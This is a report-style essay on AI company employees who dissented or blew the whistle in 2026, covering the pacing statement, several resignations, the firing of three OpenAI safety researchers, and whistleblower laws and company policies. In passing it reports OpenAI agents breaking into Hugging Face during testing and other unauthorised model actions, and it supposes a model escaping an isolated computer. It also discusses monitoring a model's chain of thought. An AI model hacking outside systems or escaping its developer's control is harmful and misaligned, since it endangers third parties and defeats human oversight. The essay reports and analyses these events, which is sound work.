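The joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet had the means to slow everyone down together. The statement therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, as Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

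The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 1,171 a day later and more than 1,300 by September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of the company's other co-founders signed it. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan; and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024.

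Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on pacing, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman said in a podcast that week that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Meta declined to comment, although Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division, had signed the statement.

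Most of these signers were agreeing with their employers rather than dissenting. Suppose two lift companies both think their new brakes need another year of testing, but whichever waits alone will lose its customers to the other. Engineers and managers at both companies could sincerely sign a letter asking the government for a way to make everyone wait, while their companies kept selling the brakes. An engineer who asked her own company to wait even if the other didn't would be dissenting. Signing may have come closer to dissent at Meta, where staff had no public endorsement to rely on.

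Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the AI developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Employees risk little by signing a statement that their chief executive has signed too, so a thousand signatures are weaker evidence of independent conviction than they would be if the employers had objected. Schulman thought the statement was also useful because it helped to establish "common knowledge". An employee who has private doubts about the pace of research now knows that many colleagues share them, and that those colleagues know it too. She can also point to her chief scientist's signature when she raises the subject. If Asch's results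 carry over to the workplace, this should make it easier for her to speak.

In his 1945 petition, Szilard asked for restraint in a decision only weeks away, and officials kept the petition from the President. The signers of 2026 asked for the means to exercise restraint later, and their employers applauded. Their request has more in common with the Franck Report's case for an international agreement. It was also easier to grant, because the government could pay for years of research on pacing without any developer slowing down. In the signers' defence, a company that agreed to slow down would need a way to check that its rivals had done the same, so it makes sense to develop the tools first.

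It is hard to find any effect on the companies' own plans. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, partly because of concern among researchers, while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. But OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

### Resigning and saying why

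The year's public resignations had begun in February. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left with a two-page, footnoted letter in which he warned that "the world is in peril" and worried about interconnected crises, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, after two years as a researcher. She wrote in the *New York Times* that she had "deep reservations" about the new advertising strategy for ChatGPT because it had "a potential for manipulating users", KFGO reported.

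David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit around the start of October and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He argued that this method makes failures inevitable and that their consequences grow as the technology becomes more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart people who worked hard and tried to make good choices.

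Robinson's dissent was strategic. He disagreed with OpenAI about whether AI can still be developed by trial and error. A lift company can improve its door sensors that way, because a bad sensor merely annoys passengers, but it can't develop brakes that way once people are riding in the lift. Hitzig's objection was also mostly strategic, though measuring whether the advertisements change what users believe or buy would test part of it.

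In Hirschman's terms, these departures combined exit with voice. Rotblat had to use a cover story when he left Los Alamos, but Hitzig and Robinson could explain their departures in national publications. Doing so would have put any vested equity they held at risk under the exit agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024.

### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Jacob Coxon drew far more attention. He had researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Early in September he announced on X that he was leaving because the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) described how his complaints about the two companies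 differed. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic equity while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

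Two people still at Anthropic then supported part of what he had written. Evan Hubinger led the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

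Coxon had written that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, while Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. Both men confirmed that AI developers hold this belief, but not that it is correct. The belief is not limited to Anthropic. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

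Hubinger and Marks largely agreed with Coxon about the hazard but stayed at Anthropic, so the remaining disagreement was about strategy. Suppose a careless developer would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe with superintelligence, and a careful one 20%. If someone will build it on the same date regardless, the careful developer makes the world safer by building it first. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and hurrying raises its own risk to 35%, the world would be safer if it had stayed out. Nobody can measure these chances, and the careful developer's staff have financial reasons to prefer the conclusion that their work makes the world safer.

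Statements like Hubinger's would have been remarkable at Exxon or Philip Morris, but they were less of a challenge to Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety and whose chief executive had signed the July statement. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for superintelligence was more awkward, especially before a share sale.

### The response in Congress

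Coxon's resignation was more effective at getting politicians' attention than at producing legislation. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported within days that dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Their proposals varied widely:

- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down any AI system.
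- Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had only four more session days before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

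Coxon's most alarming claim was a forecast, so lawmakers could not check it by issuing a subpoena. A tobacco hearing or a shuttle inquiry, by contrast, could centre on particular documents and decisions. His colleagues' support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee, but Congress would still have had to choose among several very different remedies.

### An executive dismissed in January

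In January OpenAI dismissed a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", KFGO reported. The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but also with the company's account. Outsiders have little evidence beyond the two sides' statements, and cannot tell from those which side is right.

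### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The later dismissals led to a longer public argument. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Both men also studied whether people could monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. The three researchers said she had also coined the term "pacing" as used in the July statement, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

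News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. A week later the three published an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the company's working norms, and that the abrupt dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had "found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a "significant breach of trust" (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026) and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

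OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not say what they were (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The table lists the specific allegations and rumours, most of which are public only because the researchers responded to them or journalists reported them.

| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's position | Unknown to outsiders |
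|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | It was his job, and OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated | Did not link the dismissals to METR | What he told METR and which rule this broke |
| Balesni's work with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Senior people supported it, he kept his managers informed and he removed sensitive details | No specifics | What he shared and who approved it |
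| Wang's access to an executive's email | OpenAI had granted it for recruiting; she asked for its removal, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes | Cited the access when dismissing her, she says | Whether computer records support her |
| A leak to *The Information*, a news site, about Astra's design | None of them was the source | No specifics | Who was |
| A board-level memo that someone had shared | Nobody at OpenAI raised it with them | No specifics | Whether it played any part |
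| Private messages to an outside researcher | They never gave confidential information to outsiders | Reportedly suspected a leak | What the messages contained |

The last of these came to light after the letter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. People leaking secrets might use this setting, but so might people who value their privacy. The setting also deletes messages that could clear the researchers or prove the company's case.

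Both sides agree that the researchers dealt with outsiders as part of their work, and Wang accepts that she opened a message she was not meant to read. OpenAI described its policies as clear, but the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was making up its internal policies as it went along. If OpenAI published the rules that applied that summer, outsiders could at least judge this part of the dispute.

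OpenAI had legitimate reasons to guard its information. At least some of the material at issue concerned its infrastructure's architecture, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan (2026) cites in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. The dismissals also followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). A company that suspects spying may reasonably become stricter with everyone. If Korbak or Balesni did pass on secret designs without permission, OpenAI could dismiss them for that even if their motive was safety.

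However, OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research access for six days after the break-in, so staff could not assume that every conversation with these groups was forbidden. A vague accusation can also frighten more people than a precise one. If OpenAI had publicly accused Wang of reading an executive's email and explained its evidence, other employees would have known what to avoid. A researcher who hears only that colleagues mishandled "sensitive information" may decide it is safest not to talk to outside evaluators at all. An employer may have privacy or legal reasons for withholding details, but doing so raises the expected burden of speaking, *C*, even for employees who have broken no rule.

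It is also unclear whether the three had dissented before OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni wrote on X that they were "fired for prioritizing safety" over OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. Yet the letter describes work that senior colleagues supported, and the researchers quoted Pachocki, the chief scientist, as agreeing that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They may have disagreed with the company about how much to tell outsiders, but not about the hazard itself. An investigator trying to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline would want to know whether OpenAI had punished employees who shared similar information but had not pressed for more safety.

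The letter did contain dissent, or at least a clear warning about what OpenAI should do next. The dismissed employees wrote that they feared the company would use their firing as a reason to give METR less access or stop working with it. They urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They also asked it to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, as long as safety depended on monitoring, and to spell out how staff may work with outside organisations.

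### Questions from Congress, and an earlier warning

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

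Casar's group had less power than Henry Waxman had over the tobacco executives in 1994, because its members were in the minority party and could not issue a subpoena on their own. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. But in November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of those models only from 20 September to 1 October, so the pause had apparently ended four weeks before the lawmakers wrote.

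In their letter, the lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the newspaper, the executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

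On the day the lawmakers wrote, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring system, when run on a replay of the break-in, had flagged the problem more than 30 hours in advance. Better monitoring might therefore have stopped the attack, although OpenAI built the new system after learning what the agents had done.

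## Legal protection for dissenters, from aviation to AI

When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, people argued about whether it had punished them for putting safety first. A court would first ask narrower questions, because a whistleblower law protects an employee only if it covers her, the subject of her report and the recipient. She must then prove a connection between her report and what the employer did to her, and the law sets the remedy if she succeeds. An employee who fails any of these conditions gets no help from the law, however generous its other terms are.

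### Aviation and nuclear power

The main US law protecting aviation whistleblowers is known as AIR21, after the Act of Congress that created it in 2000. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects whistleblowers in the nuclear industry.

| | AIR21 | Section 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors | Employees of nuclear operators and their contractors |
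| Subjects | Violations of FAA rules or other federal aviation safety law | Violations of federal nuclear safety law |
| Recipients | The employer or the federal government | The employer, federal regulators or Congress |
| Time to complain of retaliation | 90 days | 180 days |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation and legal costs | The same |

The rules of proof are similar in both. Suppose a mechanic tells the FAA about cracked wing parts in March, and her airline fires her in April, saying she was often late. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing, but not that it was the main reason. The airline must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her for lateness anyway. That will be hard to prove if her manager had put up with ten late arrivals before the report.

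Employees still often lose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, uses AIR21's procedure. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the act, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company, a gap Congress closed in 2010. The figure does not show how many of the remaining employees won, and some of the dismissed complaints were probably weak. Cases can also be slow. AIR21 gives the department 60 days to investigate, but John Barnett's complaint against Boeing was about seven years old when he died.

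Both statutes protect reports of violations, which works fairly well where regulators have written detailed safety rules. A mechanic who sees something dangerous can usually name a rule it breaks. Curtis Ewbank would have had more trouble, because Boeing could lawfully build the 737 MAX without the airspeed system he wanted. Most warnings about AI also described no violation when the "right to warn" letter appeared in 2024.

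### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only when they report that someone has broken the law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, created new rules for AI developers and protections for some of their staff who report a danger, even if no one has broken a rule.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list is probably longer now, because developers keep training bigger models.

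A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A company that cuts short the testing it promised in its framework therefore breaks state law, and any employee who reports this to a government agency is legally protected.

Fewer people can report a danger when nobody has broken a rule. They must be "covered employees", which the statute, as published by FindLaw, defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This might mean most people whose work touches on safety or only a small team, and courts may have to decide. The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.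 The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in could have described a cyberattack by an AI acting without human oversight. But to be protected, she would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot calculate such figures for a new kind of risk. It also points out that even a huge cyberattack falls outside the definition if a human directs the model.

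The law protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee who can investigate, but not reports to journalists. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. Under the text on FindLaw, the company must send the person who reported a monthly update and share reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except anyone accused in them. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. She could therefore use it properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

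SB 53 uses a burden of proof like AIR21's. A judge can order temporary relief, such as keeping an employee in her job while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues. An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees. Two whistleblower lawyers complained in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the law does not explicitly let her recover lost income or compensation for distress. LawAI expects she could still win damages in a lawsuit. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation.

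Contractors get no protection, although AI developers often hire them to test models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the bill, which Anthropic supported.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors and, as LawAI notes, members of the whistleblower's family. This matters because both partners in a couple may work for AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. An employee can report to her employer or go straight to a public authority. The directive also protects her if she goes to the press after the authorities have failed to act, or because she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it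 acted for another reason.

A lawful strategy is not a breach just because an employee thinks it is reckless. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the employee could argue that a sufficiently reckless strategy breaks that duty. The directive works through the laws of the member states, so it may do little for someone fired in San Francisco.

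### Bills in Congress

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S.1792, on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal the most advanced systems, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

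The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to act. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak protection against spies would probably have counted as a report of security weaknesses. But he shared it with the board, and a court might have had to decide whether directors are "working for the employer".

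An employee would have to meet AIR21's standard of proof. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. If the Department of Labor had not decided the case within 180 days, she could take it to federal court and have a jury hear it. No contract could waive these rights.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but think the words "failure to appropriately respond" would let a company point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee had nothing protected to report. They also want the bill to cover evaluators, such as METR's staff, who do not work for the developer whose models they test. Another proposal would protect employees on work visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country along with their jobs.

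The bill also does not say whether back pay includes shares. Anthropic engineers reported median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose a researcher earns $280,000 a year in cash and the same in shares, and is out of work for a year. If the court counts only cash, double back pay gives her $560,000, which equals the cash and shares she missed. But if the shares have since tripled in value, she has lost $1.12 million, and the award covers half of it.

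In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

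Two other proposals offer less protection. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would protect only people who report violations of federal law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argued that this adds little, because California and other states already protect such reports. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, takes its rules for AI developers from that draft but omits the whistleblower section, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Its sponsors also list SB 53 among the state laws it would override. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, California employees might lose some of the state rules whose violation they can now report, without gaining federal protection against retaliation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

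### Secrecy agreements and securities law

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, forbids anyone from impeding reports to the agency of possible violations of securities law. A company can break the rule with a confidentiality agreement that might discourage such reports, even if nobody kept quiet because of it.

The rule applies to private companies too, but employees have more to report once a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do when Jacob Coxon resigned. A listed company has to tell investors about its business and its risks, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report that the company misled investors. If an AI developer falsely told shareholders that it tested every model for a month, an employee might have a securities complaint even if no AI law required the test, and might also receive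 an award. The SEC had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

But the SEC's rule would not free her to tell a newspaper or an AI safety agency about the same tests. S.1792 would make a gag clause unenforceable against a protected report. That would help an employee who knows her rights, but not one who reads a contract like OpenAI's old exit agreement, believes it and stays silent. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to copy the SEC's rule, so that imposing such a contract would itself be illegal.

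### A reckless strategy that breaks no rule

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco trains models for a large, publicly traded AI developer. The company follows its published framework and tells investors the truth. She thinks it is reckless to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. She says so to her manager, then writes to the state Attorney General and a US senator, and the company fires her.

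| Law | Would it protect her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AIR21 and section 211 | No | She works in the wrong industry |
| California's general law | No | She has no violation to report |
| SB 53 | Probably not | She may not be a covered employee, and the danger is not specific |
| EU directive | Probably not | She works in California and knows of no breach |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and the SEC's rule | No | The company has not misled investors |
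| S.1792, if enacted | Doubtful | She and the senator both qualify, but the danger must be "substantial and specific" |

Bullock and Arnold support S.1792 but accept that it would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

Now suppose she has also seen the company's latest model escape from an isolated computer during a test, and managers plan to train a stronger model with the same safeguards. She now has a particular danger to report, as well as her view of the strategy. S.1792 would be much more likely to protect her letter to the senator, unless the company could show it had responded appropriately. SB 53 might protect her letter to the Attorney General if managing such risks were part of her job and an escape could plausibly cause enough damage. Neither law would protect her if she posted her concerns on X, as Coxon did.

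### Trade secrets, security and bad faith

A very broad law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold reply that S.1792 protects only reports to government officials and people inside the company. But this limit leaves an employee unprotected if officials ignore her and she goes public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if other channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent, unless the information was classified. Like the "right to warn" letter, their proposal leaves open who decides whether the other channels have failed.

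Reporting to the government carries a security risk. A report about how to steal an AI model would be valuable to a spy, and LawAI notes that SB 53 sets no confidentiality requirements for reports to state officials. Legislators could add such requirements without narrowing what employees may report.

The bill would not protect bad-faith claims, since an employee must reasonably believe what she reports. An employer could still dismiss her if it could prove an independent reason. Bullock and Arnold add that the bill would not delay a product or prescribe any safety practice, since a company could comply by not retaliating. That understates the burden on an honest employer, which might have to defend in court its dismissal of a poor performer who had also made a report.

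Such a case would at least bring out evidence. If Korbak, Wang and Balesni could show that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove which policies they had broken and that it would have dismissed them anyway.

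## How far AI developers meet the seven conditions

The law protects only some AI employees who dissent, so a lot depends on what their companies allow. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for staff who want to raise a concern. Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had not done so by January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees who report dangers or wrongdoing.

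### Who can act on a warning

At OpenAI, a warning can reach the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This gives some power to people outside the chain of management, but delaying a release may come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a delay would not have prevented that attack. Directors may also hesitate to use their power, since most of those who dismissed Altman in 2023 had left the board within days.

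Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety framework, to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, held this post in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A report about Kaplan would go to the company's president. Either could probably get a training run stopped, but both also help set the plans that a dissenter might question.

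Outside auditors may soon become another check. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from the team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

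The companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

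A member of the internal team who finds that a monitoring system doesn't work should be able to get that finding to the directors. The accord does not provide a separate route for a researcher who thinks the next model should wait but has no failed control to report. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as Merck paid for the inquiry that cleared its managers over Vioxx. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers had shown the danger of this approach. He leads AIWI, so he was already campaigning for stronger protection.

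The European Commission has more power than an auditor. The AI Act lets it restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, and in late 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting breaches, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. But the Commission would find it hard to stop a training run in California. US law requires a regulator's approval for a new airliner, but not for the release of an AI model.

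### What happens to a report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published after the dispute over the company's exit agreements, was three pages long and dealt mainly with misconduct. The 13-page revision, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. An employee can therefore raise a safety concern without identifying a broken rule.

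| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Breaches of law or the staff handbook | Misconduct, and any AI safety concern | Suspected breaches of its safety framework |
| Who can report | Employees and contractors | Employees, interns and contractors | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners |
| Anonymous channel | Yes | Yes | Yes, through an outside company's software |
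| Who handles reports | Mainly the legal team | Compliance team, with subject experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president |
| Regular public figures on outcomes | None | None promised | None promised, though Anthropic says it will monitor the system |

When an OpenAI employee reports a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If satisfied, the team may close the matter. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board committee. OpenAI says this is "not considered a formal investigation".

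NASA's procedure gives a dissenter more control than OpenAI's, because she can appeal as far as the administrator. At OpenAI the compliance team decides how far a concern goes, and AIWI found no right of appeal. OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most decisions. But Griffin's decision to launch Discovery in 2006 might have passed the same test, and NASA still recorded who disagreed and why.

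OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating an employee, but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Employers need to be able to criticise poor work, but two Boeing engineers said their poor performance reviews were retaliation, and an OpenAI employee in their position might struggle to show that the review was dishonest.

AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI developer's. But it also found that the policy did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates for whistleblowers or the quarterly reports to directors that California's SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide both in practice.

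Anthropic's published policy is narrower, but its *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, alongside the anonymous channel. The company has also informally told METR how much staff use its reporting system. Regular figures would be much more useful to employees trying to estimate *p*, the chance that speaking changes the decision. Two developers could have identical written policies even if one received 40 safety reports in a year and changed its plans after ten of them, while the other received two and changed nothing.

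She would also want to know the risk. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that people who first reported internally accounted for 75% of successful whistleblower cases but 95% of documented retaliation cases. If both percentages described the same group of whistleblowers, reporting internally first would carry about six times the risk of retaliation:

(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3

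The percentages describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. There is also reason to expect a gap, because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

The other three developers have disclosed little. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025)). That reason is weak, because people deciding whether to work there might also want to read the policy. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing theirs. One AI company, which AIWI would not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get such policies published.

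### Contracts, papers and personal statements

Legal protection is partial at all five developers because California and EU laws cover some reports of danger but not general objections to strategy. Contracts and company rules therefore matter a good deal. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause in 2024. According to AIWI, Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

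Meta has been less forgiving. It used an arbitration clause in the contract of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, to stop her promoting a critical memoir she had published. On stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. She was not an AI researcher, and her contract may have been unusual, but a Meta scientist thinking of writing a similar book would have to consider the risk of similar treatment.

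Google can still control what its researchers publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. A company can have good commercial reasons to delay a paper, as DeNoble accepted at Philip Morris. But Gebru's dispute with Google showed how hard it is for outsiders to distinguish a commercial or scientific objection from an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

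Employees seem freer to make personal statements. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic have written on X, under their own names, that AI might kill everyone. What they may tell an outside expert is much less clear. OpenAI's policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The company needs some such rule to protect its secrets, but safety staff also have to talk to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had left everyone at OpenAI "guessing where the line is".

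### Shares and the next job

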